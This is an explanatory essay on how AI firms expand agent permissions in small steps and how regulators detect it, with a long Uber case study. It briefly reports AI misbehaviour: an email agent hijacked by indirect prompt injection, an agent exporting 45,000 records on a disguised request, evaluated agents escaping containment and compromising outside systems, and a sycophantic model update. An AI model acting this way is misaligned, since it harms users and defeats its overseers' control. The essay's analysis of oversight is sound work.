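# Incremental boundary pushing by AI firms and how regulators detect it

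## How small expansions can escape review

Boundary pushing means expanding what a product does, or what a firm does with people's data, beyond what users or regulators previously accepted. It is incremental when it happens through many changes, each too small to prompt a review by itself. The term doesn't imply intent or harm, since a firm can push a boundary by accident and some boundaries should move. Software firms have revised their products in small steps for decades, but AI products can expand further this way. A program that only answered questions last year may send messages, edit files and spend money this year, often after only an update on the firm's servers.

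An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email, running commands or buying goods, as well as producing text. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents. There is therefore seldom a particular day on which a chatbot becomes an agent and a review falls due. A deployer here is an organisation that puts an AI system to use or offers it to users, and it may also be the system's developer. The EU's AI Act defines the word more narrowly. Under Article 3, a deployer uses a system under its own authority, while a firm that develops a system and markets it under its own name is a "provider".

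A permission covers what an agent may reach or do, and whether a person must approve it first. Either can change without the other. According to OpenAI's help pages, changing an app's permission setting in ChatGPT affects when ChatGPT asks before using its access to, for example, a mailbox, but not the access itself. A default is the setting that applies to users who haven't chosen one, so a firm that changes a default changes the product for everyone who never opens the settings page. A firm's data practice is what data it collects, how long it keeps it, what it uses it for and who receives it. The baseline is the fixed earlier state against which an observer measures later changes.

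### An invented email assistant

Suppose a firm launches an assistant that reads a user's mail and answers questions about it. The firm stores copies of the messages only to keep search fast. Users accept these terms, and the firm's privacy officer approves them. Over the next two years, the firm releases five updates to this baseline version.

| Update | Beside the version before | Beside the launch version |
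|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts replies. | The user still checks and sends every word. | Software writes in the user's name. |
| The assistant sends a reply once the user approves it. | The user saves a copy and paste. | Text written by software reaches other people. |
| The firm trains its models on the stored messages, unless the user switches this off. | The firm collects nothing new. | Private letters feed a commercial product, including letters from people who never signed up. |
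| The assistant sends replies without approval. | Users were approving almost every draft anyway. | People receive messages that no human has checked. |
| The assistant pays bills that arrive by mail, up to a monthly limit. | It already acts without asking, and the limit caps the loss. | A program that could only read can now spend money. |

Everything in the middle column is true, and a reasonable person could approve all five updates on those grounds. The same person would almost certainly have said no if the updates had been proposed together on launch day, as a program that reads all of a user's mail, writes to anyone in the user's name, pays bills without being asked, and gives the correspondence to its developer as training data.

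Part of that refusal comes from unfamiliarity, which two years of good service might fairly overcome. The rest is better founded, because the risks of the separate updates multiply each other. Language models have trouble telling text they should work on from instructions they should follow, so a stranger can hide commands in an email, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that when the agent also has tools, such commands can turn into actions in the outside world. At launch, a hostile message could spoil a summary, but after the fifth update it could make the agent move money before anyone looked. The later updates had made reading mail dangerous without changing the permission to do it, so the privacy officer's original judgement of that permission was out of date.

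Wang and colleagues describe a similar case at a financial services firm. An agent built to reconcile accounts exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded as routine administration. The export did not require approval.

Products on the market have taken some of the steps on the invented path. ChatGPT could only read and summarise content from connected Google and Microsoft apps until 18 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could also send email and edit documents, according to *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps*. In June a TechRadar reviewer sent an email by clicking "Allow" on a prompt (*I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*). Users can now set ChatGPT to ask every time, to read automatically, to take low-risk actions automatically, or to take every supported action without a further prompt, according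 to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that some plugins let users review and confirm financial transactions, such as asset trades, inside the chat.

The resemblance has limits. The permissions do form a sequence, but nothing in it points to concealment. OpenAI publishes these settings, warns that the widest one carries elevated risk, and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. The user still confirms each trade. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it does not train its general models on data from connected Google apps, with three exceptions, including content that ends up in ChatGPT's response.

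### Three ways past a review

Some updates escape review because nobody outside the firm sees them. When the email firm starts to train on messages it already stores, nothing on the user's screen has to change. Permissions can also hide a change. An app that connects to Gmail asks the user for one or more "scopes", each giving access to a defined part of the account. Google's published list for developers has a single scope for managing drafts and sending email. If an assistant has this scope for writing drafts, Google does not require new consent from the user before the assistant starts sending them. Notebookcheck found that ChatGPT's Gmail connection requests a broader scope that covers reading, composing and sending. Such a consent screen shows the most an app could do, so someone who watches only that screen will see no change as the app gradually does more.

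The firm itself may not notice a small expansion. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses agents that build up memory across sessions, or come to use their tools in ways the provider did not anticipate. Unless the provider keeps records from which it can replay the agent's choices, it cannot tell a real shift in behaviour from random variation. Everyone lacks information in these cases, and redrafting the legal test for a review does not help while the change remains undetected. The remedies are duties to disclose, logs, tests of the live product and powers to inspect, all of which produce that information.

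Firms make other updates openly, but these fall below every threshold for review. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, before they go on sale. A later change is a "substantial modification" only if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's assessed purpose.

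CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses a hospital case to show how such a test can miss a growing risk. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a research body. Its members include Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which gave support or input to the series.) One vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses those scores to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. The ward alarms may then perform worse although nobody has altered them, so the risk to patients can change without a substantial modification to either system.

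The email assistant might never reach that test. CERRE notes that general-purpose assistants usually have no initial assessment to serve as a baseline, even after the provider adds agent features. Where one exists, the provider has some choice over how broad to make it, and the more future changes it covers, the fewer will later count as modifications. Overly broad definitions are also a risk in data protection. The *Tech Futures* report on agents (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, lists the risk that organisations will define their purposes for using personal information too broadly in order to make room for open-ended tasks.

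Lawmakers or regulators have to write thresholds so that small changes count together, because closer monitoring does not help when everyone can already see the changes. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications". The final text has only "a change", which leaves room for argument over whether several updates can together count as a substantial modification.

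Small expansions can also pass per-step review, in which a reviewer with full information and the power to refuse compares each update with the previous version. Each accepted update then becomes a reason to accept the next. For example, the email firm's privacy officer receives a request to drop the approval click and agrees because users approve nearly every draft. Six months later, the assistant's existing ability to act without asking supports a request to let it pay bills.

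The officer's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues warn that an approval step can become a rubber stamp, so near-total approval may show only that users have stopped reading the drafts. Reviewers' sense of what is normal can also shift quickly. In a survey of large American firms by the trade publisher PYMNTS, which Biometric Update reported, the share of chief information officers who denied agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 percent in August 2025 to 63.3 percent in November.

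The remedy here is cumulative review, which takes little extra work. The same officer, with the same powers and the same file, also compares the new version with the launch version and judges the sum of the changes. Dutta and Moharir call the gradual growth of what an agent may do "agentic authority drift" and propose a structured record of an agent's permissions that software can compare across versions. Such a record helps only if the reviewer keeps the launch version and compares later versions with it.

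It is easy to apply the wrong remedy, because each one fixes a different problem. If a regulator's legal threshold is too high, more notices will only tell it more about changes it cannot act on. A well-drafted threshold will not catch training that no outsider knows about. And a regulator with good information and ample powers can still approve each update in turn, up to the fifth, if nobody has set a fixed baseline for comparison. A single product may need all three remedies, as the email assistant probably would.

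### Competing explanations, and who is watching

A run of updates like this one has three possible explanations:

- **Deliberate strategy:** the firm expects users or regulators to refuse the whole, and splits it into pieces that will pass.
- **Unintended drift:** separate teams make changes for sensible local reasons and arrive at a total that nobody chose.
- **Justified improvement:** the product earns wider permissions through a good record, and the firm grants them as the evidence comes in.

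All three explanations can produce the same release notes, so the sequence of updates alone cannot show which one applies. Each is also plausible. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) recommends the kind of graduated trust described in the third explanation for companies' software agents, while Wang and colleagues found that in 44 of 695 publicly reported incidents, authority that users had delegated for one purpose spread to others. More than one explanation can also apply to the same product. The email firm might have had good evidence for automatic sending and a purely commercial motive for training on the messages.

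Oversight of such changes is divided. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on personal data, so they would handle the email firm's move to training. Consumer protection agencies deal with misleading claims and unfair terms, such as a default that a firm changes without telling anyone. AI regulators, which in the EU include the Commission's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, apply the rules on AI systems and models. Auditors check a firm against a standard or its own promises, and the firm often invites and pays them. Watchdog groups and journalists can choose whom to investigate but can't compel an answer. In October 2026, after securing data protection changes or commitments from ten large AI developers, the ICO extended its scrutiny to agents and opened a six-week call for evidence, as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers,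 turns to AI agents*.

The five updates to the email assistant would fall to several of these authorities, and the payments would also fall to a financial regulator. Each authority would then see a smaller expansion than the user experiences. In Britain, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum partly addresses this problem. Through it, the ICO is working with partner regulators on questions about agents that span their remits.

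## Why firms expand in small steps

A regulator that discovers all five updates to the email assistant still does not know why the firm made them. A firm that planned the sequence will probably look for a way around any new rule, whereas a firm that had no overall plan may change course once someone shows it the updates' combined effect. If the assistant had proved reliable enough to justify its wider permissions, the regulator may have little to object to.

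### Strategy

Political scientists use the term "salami tactics" for taking something in slices, each too thin to be worth a fight. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand, traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut away more and more of their own party. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, illustrates the tactic with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it. When nobody objects, he stands up, which gets no more of him wet. He then wades at the same depth before going gradually deeper, until he is swimming and his parents ask only that he stay in sight.

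The parents in Schelling's example watch the whole time, but their rule is still hard to enforce because nobody can define a commitment in full detail. Every commitment has a threshold below which a breach brings no response, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. An intruder can look for it at little risk by trespassing slightly and calling it an accident if anyone protests. If nobody does, the trespass becomes a precedent. The method works best where conduct varies continuously, because no single step is then big enough to justify the response that the defender promised.

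Expanding an AI agent's permissions gradually resembles salami tactics, in which each step is too small to provoke a response. A firm can start by having its agent ask for approval before every action, then only before risky ones, then let it spend up to a cap, then raise the cap. Regulators also let some small breaches pass because they lack the resources to litigate them all. But a regulator can punish a small breach without risking a war, so it has less reason than a Cold War government to let one pass. Schelling adds that salami tactics sometimes fail, as they did for the Soviet Union in Cuba, and that a defender who occasionally reacts to something trivial makes probing less attractive.

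Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, describe a more open strategy. A regulatory entrepreneur enters a business that needs the law to change, and makes changing the law part of the business plan. Such firms start in a legal grey area, or break the law, and try to grow "too big to ban" before officials can act. Then they call on their customers for political support. In a 2016 draft of the article, Barry and Pollman cite the fantasy sports sites FanDuel and DraftKings, which put growth ahead of profit and spent heavily on prizes and advertising. When New York's attorney general decided in 2015 that the sites were breaking the law, DraftKings pointed to its more than half a million customers in the state. Uber took the same approach with taxi regulators. These firms don't necessarily need a new statute, since a credible promise not to enforce the old one serves them just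 as well.

This strategy, however, depends on speed and scale, and not much on small steps. Barry and Pollman contrast it with that of American banks, which were once legally confined to particular areas and gradually weakened the limits on new branches by repeatedly pushing against them. The email assistant is more like the banks. Still, both methods can leave a regulator facing a large business that many people already use. A firm with a huge user base can combine them, because even a small change reaches millions of people the day it is released.

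Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes a four-stage cycle by which firms such as Google take control of personal data. In the first stage, incursion, the firm takes data without asking. In the second, habituation, people get used to the product while lawsuits and inquiries drag on. In the third, adaptation, the firm responds to pressure it can no longer ignore by making concessions that satisfy officials or the public for a while. In the fourth, redirection, the firm gets what it wanted through a product or method that the concessions don't cover. One of Zuboff's main examples is Google's Street View, whose camera cars also collected data from home Wi-Fi networks.

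Zuboff's cycle extends Schelling's account by predicting what happens after the defender finally reacts. It is hard to refute, because a firm that refuses to back down fits the incursion stage and one that backs down fits the adaptation stage. But an investigator can check the redirection stage by looking for the abandoned practice in the firm's other products.

Barry and Pollman concede that outsiders have difficulty telling whether a particular firm is breaking the law on purpose, but firms sometimes put their plans in writing. Tesla wanted to sell cars directly to customers, which many states prohibited, and it told investors in the registration statement for its initial public offering that it would have to persuade regulators that its business model was valid. Barry and Pollman think regulatory entrepreneurs can help remove laws that protect a small group, such as car dealers, at the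 public's expense, although the same firms will also fight for laws that suit only themselves.

### Drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Deviance is normalized when an organisation comes to treat a breach of its own standards as normal because no disaster has followed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and applies the idea to AI developers.

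In the years before 1986, engineers openly documented erosion in the O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, NASA took the flight as further evidence that the design was safe. The launch schedule kept slipping. Staff had once had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but by January 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. On the night of 27 January, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. The launch went ahead, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

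In Vaughan's account, the people who authorised the launch were competent and sincerely believed that it was safe. She contrasts them with the "amoral calculator", who knowingly breaks a safety rule when the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker adds that organisations under lasting competitive pressure move toward the edge of safe operation through small adaptations, each of which makes the next easier to justify. The email firm could drift in the same way if, after a month of automatic sending without a serious complaint, the team raised the limits and cited that month as evidence.

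Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in earlier research on such failures, and argue that all four now operate at AI developers:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like friction. Developers compete with each other for customers and prestige, and the rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure.
- **False assurance from past success** leads a developer to treat good test scores and an uneventful release as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. Each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model.
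- **Structural secrecy** requires nobody to hide anything. Safety teams, product teams and executives work apart, so a warning may never reach the person who decides on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens as regulators and firms grow used to working together. AI developers already write, run and enforce many of the safety tests that are supposed to constrain them.

Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident as a sign that the danger is real. In that incident, agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organisation's live systems. This shows that containment can fail during a test, but it doesn't show that drift caused the failure.

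The case for drift in AI is still mostly an analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which they seldom do for an organisation that has not failed. These disasters can show how drift works but, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, not how often it ends in disaster, because the sample leaves out every organisation that relaxed a rule and came to no harm. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes it less likely that the three cases are oddities, but it doesn't establish how often drift leads to failure.

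Unlike an AI developer, NASA also had mature procedures to drift from. In a new technology, whatever the industry does tends to become the standard, so an AI firm can drift a long way without breaking any written rule.

### How a person's own misconduct escalates

Some people fall between the calculating executive and the sincere engineer. They knowingly bend a rule a little and later bend it a lot. In four laboratory experiments, each with several rounds, David Welsh and colleagues (2015) found that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually than when a large temptation arrived suddenly. They attributed the difference to moral disengagement, which means talking oneself out of applying one's own standards. The effect was weaker when the researchers first put participants in a cautious frame of mind.

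Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* describes a 2016 experiment by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues. They showed 80 adults pictures of glass jars that held between £15 and £35 in pennies. Each participant advised a partner on how much money was in the jar. The partner, played by an actor, saw only a smaller picture. The researchers varied who gained from a wrong estimate. Participants' lies grew over the session when lying benefited them, but not when it benefited only their partner.

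The team also scanned the brains of 25 participants. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, fell as participants kept telling self-serving lies. According to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a fall in this response from one round to the next predicted how much dishonesty would increase in the following round.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) asked 40 people to roll a die in private 90 times and report each result, on the understanding that higher numbers would earn more money. Honest reports would average about 3.5. The reports averaged 3.82 in the first half of the session and 3.70 in the second, so people may have lied slightly less as they went on, but the difference fell just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

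This was not a direct replication, because participants had to memorise letters at the same time and expected payment for every round in which they remembered correctly, whereas Sharot's team based payment on one random round. Reis and colleagues suspected that the payment rule explained the different results, but varying it in a second experiment had no effect on lying. They also point out that researchers have failed to replicate several basic findings on dishonesty.

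Escalation may therefore depend on details of the task that nobody has identified. Results from volunteers rolling a die also may not carry over to companies, where people decide in groups, keep records and may see nothing wrong in what they are doing. If the finding about self-interest carries over, misconduct should escalate faster where employees' bonuses depend on the expansion, and an investigator with access to the bonus scheme could look into that.

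### Improvement

Developers justify small steps as "iterative deployment." OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argues that gradual releases let a firm learn from real use while the stakes are still fairly low, and give people and institutions time to adapt. Small updates also make engineering sense, because a faulty one does less damage and engineers can find the cause more easily among fewer changes. The realistic alternative to many small releases may be one large release, made with less experience.

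Barkett and colleagues criticize the developers but accept part of the premise. A technology is easiest to control early, but nobody understands its effects until many people are using it. Small releases can provide some of that understanding sooner.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It admitted that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because its measurements and early user feedback looked good. The quick withdrawal is what a defender of iterative deployment would hope for, but the decision to release the update despite the testers' doubts looks more like a case of false assurance.

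Only a long record of good performance can justify wider permissions. Suppose the email assistant has sent 3,000 messages without a serious mistake. If its true error rate were one in 1,000, it would have about a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). The record makes an error rate well above one in 1,000 unlikely, but it can't rule out a rate somewhat below that. At a rate of one in 2,000, an assistant that sends a million messages a day would make about 500 serious mistakes daily.

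This calculation assumes that future messages resemble past ones. An email that a criminal has written to hijack the assistant differs from past messages, just as a shuttle launch in freezing weather differed from earlier flights. A clean record is some evidence of safety, but only for conditions like those in which the firm collected it. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

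Under one kind of staged release, a firm moves to the next stage unless someone can show that the previous one failed. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the reversed burden of proof at NASA. They recommend that a firm proceed only with positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can halt a release be independent of those who can ship it.

Iterative deployment also works only if the firm can undo its mistakes. The email firm can restore the approval click in an afternoon, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster, and it can't simply delete private emails from a model already trained on them. The case for iterative deployment is therefore much stronger for automatic drafts than for training on users' emails.

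### What each explanation predicts

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test based on timing. If a firm is learning, its policy revisions should come after new safety information, whereas if it is normalizing deviance, they should come after competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and the policies' wording should grow more permissive over the years.

The test can help distinguish improvement from drift, but it does not rule out a deliberate strategy, because a firm with one would also respond to its rivals. Permissive wording is weak evidence by itself, because a firm has good reason to relax a rule when it finds that a risk is smaller than it had feared. To tell strategy from drift, an investigator has to find out what people at the firm knew, and when. Drift can become strategy if a firm notices how far it has expanded in total and decides to keep quiet about it.

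| Evidence | Strategy | Drift | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Staff discuss the end state early, along with what users or regulators would refuse and how to time or divide the releases. | Each team justifies its own change, often by citing earlier approvals. Nobody describes the total. | Staff set the evidence required for a step before taking it, and record the results. |
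| Notice to users | The firm gives the minimum notice that the law requires, or campaigns for public support once it has many users. | Notices describe single changes, and some changes get none because no team is responsible for the whole. | The firm explains the change and its reasons, and lets users decline where it can. |
| Reversals | The firm retreats under pressure and later brings the practice back in another form. | The firm rarely reverses a change before a serious incident. | The firm reverses changes that miss its own targets, often before outsiders complain. |
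| Response to bad news | Managers weigh the cost of stopping against the cost of exposure, and may withhold the news. | Staff reclassify the problem as a familiar one, or the warning never reaches the people who decide. | The firm pauses, investigates and asks for stronger evidence before the next step. |
| Timing of changes | Changes follow rivals' launches and gaps in enforcement. | Changes follow deadlines and rivals' launches. | Changes follow new evidence about safety. |

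## Ride-hailing: how evasion and unpermitted expansion were discovered

Between 2010 and 2018 Uber, which connects passengers with drivers through a phone app, broke or disputed rules on taxis, personal data and self-driving cars. The detection lag, the time between a change in conduct and its discovery by someone able to act on it, ranged from hours to more than three years. Outsiders can compare Uber's public conduct with its private reasoning because, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a former lobbyist leaked more than 124,000 internal records.

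### Launches without licences

In 2010 Uber was called UberCab and operated only in San Francisco. The city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousine services, both sent it cease-and-desist letters. According to VentureBeat, the agencies objected that it had no carrier permit and charged by distance. UberCab dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Its chief executive, Ryan Graves, argued that the company only connected passengers with drivers who already held state licences.

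Anyone could download the app, so the authorities found the service easily, but they had more trouble stopping it. By October 2012 Uber had spread to nearly a dozen cities, and Claims Journal (2012) reported that Californian regulators were reluctant to fine two newer companies that were also ignoring their orders. Two former employees later told the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that Uber sometimes disregarded such orders when it thought immediate enforcement was unlikely.

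The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued $20,000 citations against Uber and its rivals Lyft and SideCar, but in 2013 it reached settlements that let all three operate while it wrote new rules. Uber argued that the commission had no jurisdiction over it. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected that argument but created a new legal category, the "transportation network company". Each firm now needed a permit, criminal background checks on its drivers, a training programme and insurance. The decision gave the state some control over safety and let Uber run a lawful version of its business, which is the outcome regulatory entrepreneurs aim for.

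Uber entered 31 countries in 2014 alone, according to ICIJ. When a consultant asked for guidance on the launch in Poland, the company's chief European lobbyist, Mark MacGann, replied that there were no case studies. He wrote that Uber launched and a legal and regulatory storm followed. Two Uber figures described the approach as asking for forgiveness instead of permission. These messages are good evidence of a strategy, but hardly a stealthy one, since each launch was a large, public step.

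### God View and the promise to monitor it

In November 2014, Uber's New York general manager was waiting for the BuzzFeed reporter Johana Bhuiyan when she got out of a car in the city. "There you are," he said. "I was tracking you." HuffPost's *Uber Settles Investigation Into Creepy 'God View' Tracking Program* attributes this account to the New York attorney general's office, which opened an investigation after Bhuiyan complained about the tracking. The manager had used "God View", an internal tool that showed the live locations of cars and customers. Gibson (2014), in *Uber investigating top executive over privacy violations*, writes that BuzzFeed reported the tool was widely available to Uber's staff.

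The incident became public within weeks, mainly because the manager had mentioned it to a journalist. In a January 2016 settlement with New York, Uber agreed to restrict access to location data and encrypt it. Uber also paid $20,000, which the attorney general's office attributed to the company's delay in reporting a data breach, although some press accounts treat the sum as the penalty for God View.

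A more serious case grew out of Uber's response to the story. On 18 November 2014 it announced that specialists were monitoring employees' access to customer accounts "on an ongoing basis". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so the statement gave it something to test. The FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* alleges that the promise soon failed:

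- In December 2014 Uber built an automated monitoring system, but did not design or staff it to cover thousands of workers.
- In about August 2015 Uber stopped using that system and began to develop another.
- For roughly the next six months it monitored access only to the accounts of certain prominent internal users, such as its own executives, unless an employee reported a colleague.
- Until May 2016 it was slow to follow up automated alerts about possible misuse.

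This sequence looks more like drift, and nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone planned it. Customers could not have noticed it, because the public statement stayed on Uber's website throughout. The FTC (2017) announced its charges and a proposed settlement in August 2017, about two years after Uber abandoned the first system. The terms included no fine but required a privacy programme and independent audits every two years for 20 years.

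Uber hid a second data breach from the FTC while the agency was investigating it. In November 2016 an attacker demanded a six-figure payment from the company. The stolen files held about 25.6 million names and email addresses, and 607,000 names with driver's licence numbers. Uber paid $100,000 through a scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws responsibly. It didn't tell its customers or the FTC until November 2017, three months after it had settled with the agency. The FTC then negotiated a stricter settlement, which it published in April 2018 in *Uber Technologies, Inc.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment*. Under the FTC's final order, Uber could face civil penalties if it failed to report certain future breaches. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

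### Greyball

Greyball was software that showed selected users a false version of the Uber app, with phantom cars or no cars. A former executive told the Post that Uber created it to keep fraudsters off the service and also used it to hide drivers from violent opponents. Operations managers later used it against officials who were ordering rides to gather evidence. In an October 2014 email, a regional manager explained that this was better than banning them because a "greyballed" user would probably conclude that no cars were available.

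Uber launched in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014. On the evening of 5 December, a city official hailed four Uber cars outside a concert hall, and all four drivers cancelled. The city described the cancellations in an affidavit when it sued. Uber agreed to leave, then returned with a permit in April 2015 under pilot rules that barred companies from blocking officials. The city had therefore suspected and prohibited this conduct almost two years before it learned how the blocking worked.

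The city also had an internal warning before the disclosure. The City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017) reports that a 2016 audit found no assurance against company-wide evasion and that the transport bureau did not verify the ride data companies supplied. Officials told the auditors they trusted the data.

The New York Times provided the explanation on 3 March 2017, in a story based on information from current and former employees. Five days later, Uber said it would stop using Greyball against officials (Fortune, 2017). Portland demanded records, received an incomplete answer, and demanded them again. On 21 April, Uber admitted that it had tagged 17 accounts and blocked 29 ride requests between 5 and 19 December 2014. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that 16 of the accounts belonged to government officials.

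To find out whether the practice had continued, the bureau compared two kinds of inspection. In the city, inspectors hailed cars through the app, so a company that recognised them could send its best drivers. At the airport, inspectors walked up to waiting cars, so the company could not choose which drivers they met. Failure rates, reasons for failure, and drivers' ages and length of service were similar in both places. This is reasonable evidence against companies having selected drivers for inspectors after April 2015, when regular inspections began. The comparison could not test the two weeks of Greyball use that Uber had admitted, and the bureau acknowledged that it could not prove the software had gone unused since.

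The bureau also sent a survey to 60 agencies elsewhere in the United States. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected Greyball or something like it, and four said they had evidence. Only seven of the 17 collected any data from ride-hailing companies. Agencies with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the practice was. Still, several cities seem to have separately noticed something odd without being able to explain it.

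Portland did not fine Uber, according to Consumerist's *Uber Also Used ‘Greyball’ Software To Evade City Transportation Officials* (2017), but the bureau recommended fines or the loss of a permit for future deception. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation but had brought no charges by the time of the Post's 2022 story. A spokeswoman for Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, said that the program existed to protect drivers from assault and that Kalanick never authorised its use for anything illegal.

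### The kill switch and the Uber Files

During raids in at least six countries, Uber remotely cut its office computers off from its servers, as many firms can do with a lost or stolen laptop. When French inspectors entered its Paris office in November 2014, a company lawyer emailed colleagues, "Please kill access now." Within thirteen minutes the computers had lost their connection. Kalanick personally ordered the same step during a raid in Amsterdam in April 2015.

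Some investigators watched the screens go dark. Court documents from Montreal describe devices resetting during two visits in May 2015. Bloomberg revealed Uber's kill switch in 2018. ICIJ and its partners published the Uber Files, based on records MacGann gave to the Guardian, on 10 July 2022. The leak also showed who had given the orders and what they said at the time.

The company's defence is partly persuasive on the question of harm. Kalanick's spokeswoman said the switch deleted nothing and Uber's legal department approved each use. Former employees said Uber generally handed over specific documents when investigators later asked for them. Prosecutors never charged the company with obstruction, and Uber says it has not used such a switch against regulators since 2017. But a Dutch lawyer told the Post that a company may not make records inaccessible once a raid has begun and officials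 have asked for copies.

### Self-driving cars, from San Francisco to Tempe

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with a person at the wheel to supervise. The company had no state testing permit, although Google, BMW and General Motors did. That same day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop, in a letter reprinted in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016).

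Uber openly refused to comply with California's rules for autonomous vehicles. State law defined these as vehicles that could drive without active physical control or monitoring by a person. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, said the law did not cover Uber's cars because they could not do this (Fortune, 2016). On 16 December, the state attorney general's office told Uber to remove the cars. The DMV then moved to revoke the registrations of 16 vehicles, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test cars, according to *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016). Uber gave in on 21 December, so the state did not have to settle what "autonomous" meant.

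It is less clear how long the DMV took to detect the programme. According to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*, the DMV's deputy counsel told reporters that it had learned of the programme on 12 December, while Uber said the cars had been on the roads for weeks. The Verge reported that the DMV knew of the testing much earlier, at a meeting on 16 September. Both dates could be right if the December one refers to the passenger service.

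Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and testing required no comparable permit. It also obtained a California testing permit for two cars in March 2017. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in 2019 that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also faulted Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. California also allowed tests with a single safety driver, so its permit requirement might not have prevented the death.

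### How far this was incremental

Little of Uber's expansion followed the pattern of the invented email assistant. Launching a taxi service without a licence is a large, visible breach, and so is refusing a direct order from a state agency. Uber did these things openly, betting that enforcement would be slow. There was a respectable argument for some of them, since taxi rules often protected existing firms from competition and California eventually legalized the new service.

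Uber took the smaller steps internally. Greyball and the kill switch both began as tools with legitimate uses, and managers later used them against officials, so a regulator reviewing a list of Uber's software would have found nothing new. Uber also quietly reduced its monitoring of staff and the size of its test-car crews. The evidence was spread across cities, and officials in each one saw only the local launch and cancelled rides.

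Officials were often the first to suspect evasion, but they rarely found out how Uber did it. Employees and journalists discovered the methods, usually after the city had settled with Uber or licensed it.

### California's staged permits and the Cruise case

By contrast, California requires driverless car firms to get approval before each expansion. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A deployment permit limits where and in what conditions the cars may drive, including the roads, speeds and weather, and a firm needs new approval to exceed those limits. The CPUC separately regulates passenger service. Firms may charge for rides under its deployment programs but not its pilot programs, and each type has versions with and without a human driver.

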